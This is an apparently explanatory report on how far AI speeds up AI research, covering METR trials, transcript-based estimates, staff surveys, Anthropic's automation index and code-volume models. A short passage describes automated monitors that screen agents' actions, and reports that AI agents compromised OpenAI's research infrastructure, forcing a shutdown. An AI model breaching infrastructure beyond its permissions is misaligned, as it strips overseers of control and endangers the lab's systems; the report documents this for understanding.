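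METR asked models to design a new AI evaluation that its researchers would want to use, a task closer to setting a research agenda. The staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR's rating has risen from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for Opus 5.5. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

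People still decide what to scale. OpenAI stressed in September that its staff set research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to scale an idea up. Agents there still rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Deciding what to scale is also the hardest step to test, because a laboratory makes few such decisions, each commits a great deal of compute, and the laboratory rarely learns what would have happened had it chosen differently.

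### How much of the work AI leads

In September, Anthropic published an index of research automation, an attempt to put one number on all of this. It uses a scale that Epoch AI proposed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, through levels at which it assists, collaborates and leads, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises.

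By August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level.

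Anthropic used Claude to measure how much work Claude does, and the grader could easily share Claude's blind spots, for example by overlooking how much a person contributed in conversation. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough that some of it is probably real. But the index records who leads a task, and AI can go from collaborating on a task to leading it without the task getting done any faster.

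### The bottleneck rule

If AI cuts the time needed for a fraction f of the work to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, the uplift formula reduces to 1 / (1 − f). Output then rises at most twofold when f is 50%, tenfold at 90%, and a hundredfold at 99%. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares people using two different models and reports a 1.8× speedup. That figure is for a task, so a researcher's whole output would probably rise by less.

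Suppose Anthropic's 26% referred to hours and that work became free. Output would rise only 1.35×. The work on which AI collaborates adds to this. If AI sped up the 26% tenfold and the next 64% by half, leaving the last 10% as it was, the uplift would be

1 / (0.26/10 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.10) = 1.8

The two speeds are hypothetical, but the result shows that partial help with most of the work can matter more than fully automating a quarter of it.

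The same rule implies that steady automation produces accelerating gains. Raising the automated share of work from zero to 10% increases maximum output by only 11%, while raising it from 80% to 90% doubles it. A laboratory that automated ten percentage points of its work every year would see output change little for several years and then rise sharply.

### People move toward the cheap work

The ceiling holds only if researchers keep doing the same mix of work, and Todd suggested that they could shift toward tasks that AI makes easier. When writing code takes almost no effort, a team can build and test five versions of an idea instead of spending an afternoon debating which one to build.

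In a simple model, output is c^f · d^(1−f), where c is code, d is everything else, and f is the share of working time that goes to code. The best split of time stays the same when coding gets faster. If AI makes coding s times faster, the researcher therefore produces s times as much code and the same amount of everything else, which multiplies output by s^f. With half the time on code, a tenfold speedup multiplies output by 3.2, compared with 1.8 under fixed proportions. A hundredfold speedup multiplies it by 10, whereas fixed proportions would limit the gain to a factor of 2.

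In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used similar economic reasoning to argue that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implied an uplift of more than 2× for its researchers. The simple model gives exactly 2× if a third of their time went to code, since the cube root of 8 is 2.

The model probably overestimates the gains from very large speedups. It assumes that more code can always make up for less of everything else, but even after agents run a thousand variants of an experiment, someone still has to decide which result justifies an expensive training run. Assuming fixed proportions is too pessimistic for the near term, when researchers have plenty of neglected work that agents could do. That assumption may fit the later stages better, when nothing else can substitute for the remaining human tasks.

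### Human review

Agents also create work for people, who have to decide whether to trust the agents' output even when it passes tests. METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

If a person hands every task to an agent, checks each result and redoes the failures from scratch, the speedup is 1 / (r + 1 − p), where r is the checking time as a fraction of the time the task would take by hand and p is the probability that the agent succeeds. With OpenAI's success rates, the formula gives the following speedups.

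| Task | Agent success without help | Speedup if checking takes 10% of the time | Speedup if checking takes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 3.2× | 2.0× |
| Tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 35% | 1.3× | 1.05× |
| Inference and serving code | 25% | 1.2× | 0.95× |

In the last row, where checking is slow, the agent makes the person slower. The calculation underestimates the speedup from agents, because a failed attempt often contains something useful, an agent can try again for the price of the tokens, and a person would stop handing over tasks that usually fail. But even an agent that never failed would give a speedup of only 10× if a person still spent a tenth of the time the task originally took checking its work.

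Laboratories can raise that limit by having AI do some of the checking. At Anthropic, one automated monitor examines agents' actions before they take effect. In August it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People review roughly the 50 most urgent of these. Spending five minutes on each of the 100,000 would require more than 200 full-time reviewers.

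These monitors look for dangerous actions, so they do little to show whether an experiment's conclusion is right, but running agents at this scale still requires them. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a container service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Some of the training later resumed under tighter restrictions.

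## How much faster people work in trials, transcripts and surveys

An uplift formula needs measurements of how quickly people work with and without AI. The most direct way to get them is a randomized trial, which randomly assigns the tasks on which people may use AI. METR ran the best-known one from February to June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers brought 246 tasks from their own projects, mostly bug reports and feature requests, which took two hours on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

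A simulated coin flip then assigned each task. When it allowed AI, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

and estimated it at +19%, so the developers took longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%. As a task speedup, the central estimate is 1/1.19, or 0.84×. The raw averages differed by even more, 34%, but the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with time forecasts that the developers had made before each flip.

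The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20%, which would be a speedup of 1.25×. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Economists and machine-learning experts who read a description of the trial were further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%.

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that AI companies replaced long ago. Time horizons are now many times longer, so the figure doesn't show what AI does for researchers today. The gap between felt and measured speed matters more now, because much of the later evidence is people's own estimates.

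### Why people misjudge their own speed

The developers were fairly good at judging how long tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They misjudged only the difference that AI made. A likely reason is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so a developer who finishes in two hours with AI never learns that the task would have taken 100 minutes by hand.

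Developers may also have mistaken less effort for less time, since some said that working with AI was less tiring. Becker and colleagues found the evidence unclear on whether developers were accepting slower work because it took less effort.

Becker and colleagues analyzed 84 hours of screen recordings, labeling what developers were doing at a resolution of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Developers probably remember code appearing quickly better than the many short spells they spent checking and discarding it.

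Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: overoptimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten rules that were not available to the AI. Some of these would not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where they thought a large speedup was possible.

AI doesn't always speed people up on unfamiliar work, though. In a randomized trial by Anthropic, 52 mostly junior engineers had to learn Trio, a Python library new to them. The group with AI was only about two minutes faster, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *What a Two-Minute Speed Gain Costs Developers in Learning*, and the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was meant to test how AI affects learning, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up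 people who only want the code.

### Developers who would not work without AI

Another weakness of the METR trial, which grew with time, was that developers left some tasks out. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admitted to holding back tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended projects also stayed out because they were hard to describe as a neat task. The participant warned that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

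METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Its 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and called them an unreliable signal.

METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), a 1.22× speedup. It estimated that new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), a 1.04× speedup. Both intervals include no effect. The returning group had been 19% slower with AI in the earlier study, so the change is large, but only 10 of the original 16 developers came back, and they may not resemble the six who didn't.

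Many developers had stopped wanting to work without AI, even when paid. Some refused to join METR's trial because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with the inconvenience.

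An invented example illustrates how large this bias can be. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI shortens eight of them by 5% and cuts the other two to 12 minutes each. With AI, all ten take 15.6 hours instead of 20, a speedup of 1.28×. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR sees 15.2 hours compared with 16 by hand and reports a speedup of 1.05×.

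*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a 6% speedup over the whole sample and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could therefore roughly tell where AI would help, which supports METR's explanation. But 12% is modest, so if the true speedup was large, the withheld tasks must have been much better suited to AI than the best of the submitted ones.

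Agents also made working time hard to record. A developer might start an agent on one task and do something unrelated until it finished, and METR had no good rule for dividing the hours. METR said in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the new data suggest recent models speed developers up materially. That is probably right, but the estimates alone can't establish it. The conclusion also depends on the direction of their bias and on what developers told METR in interviews.

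### Reading the logs instead

METR looked for a cheaper method that didn't require anyone to give up AI. Every session with a coding agent leaves a transcript of what the person typed and what the agent did. Anthropic had already used Claude to read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Claude estimated that AI cut the time by 80%, a task speedup of 5×.

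Amy Deng of METR (2026) applied this idea to 5,305 transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenAI's GPT-5 read a compressed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful output. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero, as did time spent setting up agents. Deng divided that estimate by the time the person actually spent, which she measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person had several sessions open.

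The seven people's results ranged from 2.1× to 11.6×, with a median of 3.9×. Allowing for variation between days widens the range to about 1.5× to 13×. The person with the highest result ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once and often kept ten or more terminal windows open, while everyone else averaged between 1 and 1.5 agents. Deng suggests that METR's trials may have missed some of the benefit of running agents in parallel, because they had developers complete one issue at a time.

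Deng treats these factors as a soft upper bound on uplift. People give agents the tasks that agents are good at, so the transcripts leave out the rest of the working day. GPT-5 also seems to overestimate how long tasks take by hand. Deng compared its estimates with 34 human ones, and they were usually within a factor of two or three, but most were longer. GPT-5 estimated times for a generic engineer, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialize in and would be quicker. The measure of time spent may add to the bias, because twenty minutes of reading an agent's output without typing counts as no time.

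The most important reason is that some of the work would never have been done by hand. One staff member checked eight finished code changes and judged that 3.5 of them, which made up about 47% of the estimated manual time, would not have existed without AI. If that work had no value at all, a factor of 4× would shrink to 2.1×. In the session with the highest figure, 196×, the user sent two messages and had the agent evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. GPT-5 estimated that this would take 785 minutes by hand, and it took about four minutes of the user's time. But probably no one would otherwise have spent 13 hours on it.

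Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced changes that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Longer working hours can't explain that, although some of those changes may have been several days' work added to the project on one day.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

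People change what work they do once AI makes some of it quicker, so there is more than one correct way to measure how much faster they work. METR (2026) distinguished three measures in May. Uplift on old tasks compares how long the work a person did before AI takes with and without it. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the work the person does now. Uplift in value is how much more useful output the person produces, whatever the mix of tasks.

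Suppose someone spends four hours of an eight-hour day on code and four on everything else, and an agent makes coding four times faster. The old day's work now takes five hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/5, or 1.6×. If the person keeps coding for four hours, those hours now produce what used to take 16. The new day's work would have taken 20 hours without the agent, so the uplift on new tasks is 20/8, or 2.5×. The uplift in value lies between these two figures. In a simple model where output is the geometric mean of code and everything else, it is 2×.

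The three measures move apart quickly as the agent improves.

| Speedup on coding | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| 4× | 1.6× | 2× | 2.5× |
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 5.5× |
| 100× | 2× | 10× | 50.5× |

If AI speeds up coding tenfold, one person could honestly report a 1.8× speedup and another 5.5×. Transcripts record the work people do with AI, so estimates based on them tend toward the right-hand column. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that adds little value and that someone does only because AI has made it easy.

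The ordering holds only if people choose their tasks well and know how much AI helps with each. The developers in METR's 2025 trial did not know how much it helped. They used AI on most of the tasks where it was allowed, and it slowed them down. If people shift their time to work where AI only seems to help, the uplift on new tasks can fall below the uplift on old ones.

Substitution also weakens estimates for the whole economy. Anthropic's economists calculated that Claude could raise productivity by about 17%. People regularly used Claude for tasks that account for 11% of wages, and the transcripts implied a speedup of 5×, so the economists multiplied 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5. METR objects that the 5× applies to the requests people sent. Someone may get a paragraph translated five times faster and still do most of a translator's work at the old speed.

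### Asking about value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work. One was how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4× to 2×. When METR asked how much AI increased their speed, the median was 3×.

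This gap is about what the simple model predicts. If a person codes for half the day and reports working 3× faster on today's tasks, the model implies that they code five times faster and that the value of their work rises 2.2×. METR had expected a larger gap because it thought many people would be building things like small websites, which take minutes with AI and would have taken them days without it.

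Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3× as valuable in March 2025 and 2× as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5× for March 2027. The 2025 estimate is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting at the time, though the trial measured a slowdown. If people in 2026 overestimated by the same factor of 1.5 as those developers, a reported 2× would be about 1.3×. That correction is crude, since the trial measured speed rather than value and the bias may have changed along with the tools.

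The rise from 1.3× to 2× would be more reliable than either number if people's bias stayed constant, but METR's respondents gave all three figures at one sitting. The trend therefore comes from memory, and anyone who has heard that AI is improving fast would probably report a rising series. METR wants to repeat the survey with the same participants, which would solve this.

METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff know about the earlier trial and correct for overconfidence. They may also correct too much, or do work that AI helps with less. METR reviewed the seven people who gave at least two answers of 10× or more. It found public output for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

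The sample is another weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to finish a long questionnaire. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. That shows people believe in the gain, but the answers varied so much that METR gives them little weight.

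### Finished code

Company records avoid the problem of self-report. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as Claude Code and a similar tool from GitHub spread through the company. It counted merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project has accepted). Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted through the four months.

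The 24% is far below the 2× that people in METR's survey reported for the same spring. The engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% covers only what command-line agents added. Engineers also chose whether to adopt the agents, and those already merging more code were more likely to try them. The estimate therefore depends on how well Murphy-Hill and colleagues corrected for such differences. Merged changes also range from trivial to important.

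Extra review work may offset some of the time that AI saves in writing code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares earlier and later adopters of AI coding tools among 718 firms. Agents raised coding productivity more than they raised software output. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes was sent back for revision. A trial that times only the person writing the code would miss this extra work and overstate the firm's gain.

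### Trials on research work

Controlled trials on AI research itself are few and small. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) timed people reproducing published results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Reproducing a result, a routine part of research, means getting someone else's code to run and checking that it gives the reported number. Five members of the team, all with master's degrees in data science, made 50 attempts, half with an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and half without any generative AI. They were randomly assigned to papers and to working with or without the agent.

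Sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with AI did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did everything after a person had started it. Nadgir and colleagues timed whole sessions, so the sessions with AI presumably include time evaluators spent waiting for the agent. A researcher who used that time for something else would get a speedup much larger than 2.11×.

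The trial has clear limits. The evaluators belonged to the team that designed it and always knew whether they were using AI. Nadgir and colleagues had no independent record of the right answers, so they could measure people's speed but not their accuracy. The papers also came with code, which suits agents.

### Why trials go out of date

A trial of this kind takes months to recruit for, run and analyze. METR started its second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. At the current pace, AI time horizons roughly triple in six months, so newer models can replace the ones tested before the results are published.

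Better models also make the comparison more expensive. The 2025 trial had 110 tasks in the group without AI, each taking about two hours. If METR ran it again with 27-hour tasks, matching the longest current time horizon, that group alone would need 2,970 hours. This would cost about $446,000 at $150 an hour, and each of the 16 developers would have to work without AI for more than a month. Developers who already dislike giving up AI for two hours would probably not agree to that. METR could keep the tasks short, but then it would leave out the work where agents may now help most.

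METR's latest design does not require anyone to work without AI. In a pilot published on November 30, 2026, METR asked every participant to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time, which excluded time spent waiting for an agent. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8× speedup. Because everyone had the same task, no one could hold back a favorite one.

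To get the speedup over working without AI, METR would have to multiply the 1.8× by the speedup that Opus 4.6 gives on the same task, which the pilot did not measure. If that were 2×, the total would be 3.6×. The task also has a score that a computer can check, unlike deciding which experiment to run next, which no trial has yet timed.

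## What laboratories report about their own staff and code

Laboratories can question researchers who use unreleased models every day and count the code those researchers produce, which METR could not do in its trials. Anthropic published several such figures in 2026, starting in February with results from a staff survey.

### The February survey

Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which is a threshold in its safety policy. Fixed test tasks could no longer settle this because the model passed most of them. Anthropic asked the staff whether three months of better tools would, more likely than not, let Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher in their own area.

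Of the 16 surveyed, eleven thought the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, three thought it was likely to, and two thought it already could. Several of those last five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one, such as a very low estimate of how much the model helped them. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could reach the threshold.

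The same people estimated how much the model raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. A 100% gain means twice the output, so the median is 2×, the mean is about 2.5×, and the range is 1.3× to 8×. If only one person answered 700%, excluding that answer lowers the mean gain from 152% to about 115%.

Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on heavy users and produced higher estimates. This time it deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure and maintenance roles, which should make the sample more typical. But the system card (the document Anthropic publishes with each new model) does not give the wording of the productivity question, so readers can't tell whether 2× refers to speed on particular tasks or to the value of a week's work. These can differ a lot, as they did in METR's survey of technical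 workers.

### METR's review

Anthropic relied on the survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR reviewed that argument at Anthropic's invitation, with access to unpublished material. It agreed with the conclusion but judged that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

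The most cautious answer staff could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 people had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought it would. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write down any percentage.

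METR also thought the survey's framing might have pushed staff toward answers that made the model look less capable, though it called this a minor issue. Anthropic put "ASL 4", the name of the next level of safeguards in its policy, in the survey's title, and told staff in the opening line that their answers were a main input for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table whose label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

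The follow-up conversations could have biased the results in the same direction, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied higher risk. Some employees may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a direct message than in a form. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. One of the five never answered the question directly. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no", and said the correct result was 15 people below 50% and one who had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

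METR rated the small sample as another minor issue. Even if the 15 respondents had been a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, their unanimous answer would be compatible with up to about 18% of all the company's researchers disagreeing. METR was more concerned about whether people can judge how AI affects their work, especially when they must guess what a model they have hardly used could do with better tools.

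METR's most important objection is that a laboratory that watches only for full replacement of researchers could miss a large acceleration in research, even if its survey were perfect. Suppose agents did all the coding, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results, while people only decided what to study. The answer to Anthropic's question would be "no", because the agents could not replace a researcher, but research might go far faster.

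METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6. The model had also been public for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it, and it made no redactions. METR wants to remove this general veto from future reviews.

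### Fourfold output with Mythos

Staff estimates rose sharply with the next model. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that technical staff estimated their productivity with the model at about 4× what it would be with no AI. That figure is the geometric mean of widely varying answers. A geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean when answers vary, so the ordinary mean must have been above 4×, compared with 2.5× for Opus 4.6, although Anthropic may have asked different people a different question.

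In a separate survey, Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the surrounding tools. Five of 16 had initially given such answers about Opus 4.6, so the proportion barely changed even though staff reported a much larger productivity gain with Mythos. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower the numbers, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it did not hold any.

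Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark and published in June, reports a March survey in which 130 employees from the company's research teams compared their output with Mythos to what they would have produced without any AI model. The median estimate was about 4× as much output with Mythos. This is probably the survey behind the figure in the system card, reported there with a different kind of average.

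The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, so it left out some of the work that staff do only because AI has made it easier. Anthropic nevertheless expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than reported, since many respondents may not have considered the biases and subtleties in the question. The company still thought it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

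If coding used to take half of a researcher's week, even instant coding would only double their output. A fourfold gain across the whole job would also require AI to halve the time spent on thinking, talking to colleagues and waiting for experiments. More likely, many respondents were thinking mainly of the tasks they give to Claude.

Anthropic also had some direct evidence that staff tend to overrate a new model. In the first weeks of using Mythos, several staff claimed it had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic checked, the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases Mythos had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic followed up mainly on positive claims, so it would not have noticed contributions that staff had underrated.

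### Greenblatt's objection

In April, Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold uplift was very unlikely. One of his objections was that Anthropic hadn't defined productivity. A 4× gain could mean that AI is worth as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Greenblatt calls this serial labor acceleration, which is the same as researcher uplift.

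An employee who answered "4×" could also have meant that AI is worth as much as having four times as many employees. This would be much less useful than everyone working four times as fast, since a larger staff does not make any single line of work go faster. Or the employee could have meant that last week's work, including work that nobody would have done by hand, would have taken four times as long without AI.

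Greenblatt guessed that serial labor acceleration was about 1.55×, or 1.75× for research engineering alone. Greenblatt believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would put it closer to 1.5× than to 4×. These are low-confidence estimates, not measurements, but they avoid the poll's ambiguity because they refer to a defined quantity.

If Greenblatt came to believe that the uplift was 4×, the expected wait for an AI that could automate coding would drop from four years to 1.3. Greenblatt estimates that such an uplift would make overall AI progress about 1.75× as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic's safety policy treats as a dramatic acceleration. This doesn't show that 4× is false, but it makes it hard to justify publishing the number without the question that produced it.

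Greenblatt also disputed Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about 40×. Greenblatt estimated 5.3×, and understood the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply about 8×. The 40× estimate is reassuring because it means that even a large further gain in productivity would leave the company far from its threshold.

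Anthropic's later statements make the 40× estimate look too high. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a report the company published in August estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold, and the private version had a central estimate just below two. If doubling progress required a 40× uplift, staff productivity would have had to rise nearly tenfold between April and August from the level already reached with Mythos.

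By early November, Anthropic had stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, with modeling help from Greenblatt, argued that the company had probably crossed it already. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

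### Eight times as much code

Counts of merged code, which is code a company has accepted into its shared codebase, don't depend on how productive people feel. Favaro and Clark reported that Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code, compared with a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025.

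Favaro and Clark also gave the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which is a stronger claim because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and started rising in 2025. The comparison with 2024 is safer. Thomas Kwa of METR noted that output per person was 2.5× the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8× in the first quarter of 2026 and 8× in the second.

The figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. If sales staff started writing small programs with Claude, they would probably lower it. A few engineers running many agents at once would raise it without changing what most people do. Favaro and Clark wrote that the "typical engineer" merged 8× as much, but an average can't establish that.

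If an engineer now produces eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. People are unlikely to type more code now than they did before they had agents. Anthropic explained that the remaining 20% includes some of Claude's work, which its attribution system misses, and files that other software generates automatically. Claude's true share is therefore probably well above 80%. The company's leaders have put it at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

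Favaro and Clark acknowledged that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though opinion was divided. Human review had become a bottleneck, so Anthropic had an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. Looking back, the company found that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

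Some of the extra code is useful work that no one would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That estimate overstates how much time Claude saved, because Anthropic would be unlikely to have assigned someone to the job for that long.

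Code volume has also grown sharply outside Anthropic. The code-hosting site GitHub recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year. Part of the increase comes from new users, and commits vary in size. Still, a fourteenfold rise in commits clearly doesn't mean that programmers are producing fourteen times as much useful software, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's eightfold rise.

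OpenAI instead reports the share of research tasks that agents complete without help. Even if the agents' work is quick to check, the October success rates imply speedups below 2× on tasks of two to eight hours, far less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. That estimate leaves out the benefit of running several agents at once, and the two companies may have measured very different work, so the comparison is weak evidence of which laboratory gains more from AI.

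### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Kwa tried to use the code count to calculate the uplift, without relying on people's impressions of their own speed. Researchers divide their time between coding and other work, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If AI makes coding faster, a rational researcher changes that division. The amount of code researchers produce therefore reflects both how fast they can write it and how much they want more of it.

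Kwa starts from the Cobb-Douglas function, the simple model of code and other work in which the best division of time stays the same however fast coding becomes. Kwa assumes that AI speeds up nothing except coding. If β is the share of time that went to coding before AI and M is the observed rise in code output, the uplift is

U = M^β

With M = 8 and half the time spent on coding, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

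This formula assumes one particular elasticity of substitution between code and other work, namely 1. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. When σ is well below 1, extra code is nearly useless unless the other work keeps up. When σ is well above 1, a researcher can get ahead mostly by writing code. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, so Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general formula that allows any elasticity:

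U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here g is how many times faster a researcher writes code. Outsiders don't know g, but they know that M is 8. So for each value of σ, Kwa could find the g that would produce eight times the code and then work out the uplift.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
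| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The uplift is nearly the same in every row, but its source differs. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers code 23 times as fast and gain by spending most of the saved time on other work. With an elasticity of 2, they code only about five times as fast but spend 83% of their time coding. The uplift varies so little partly because M happens to be 8. The effect of σ almost cancels out when M is near e², or about 7.4. At a very different multiple, the uplift would depend more on σ.

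Kwa rules out elasticities below 0.5 because they would require coding speedups above 23× and researchers spending less than 17% of their time on code. At an elasticity of zero, researchers would never want more than twice as much code, however fast they could write it, so an eightfold rise in code would be impossible. The case against values slightly below 0.5 is weaker, since some engineers now leave long jobs to agents. Anthropic could check by measuring how its staff spend their time.

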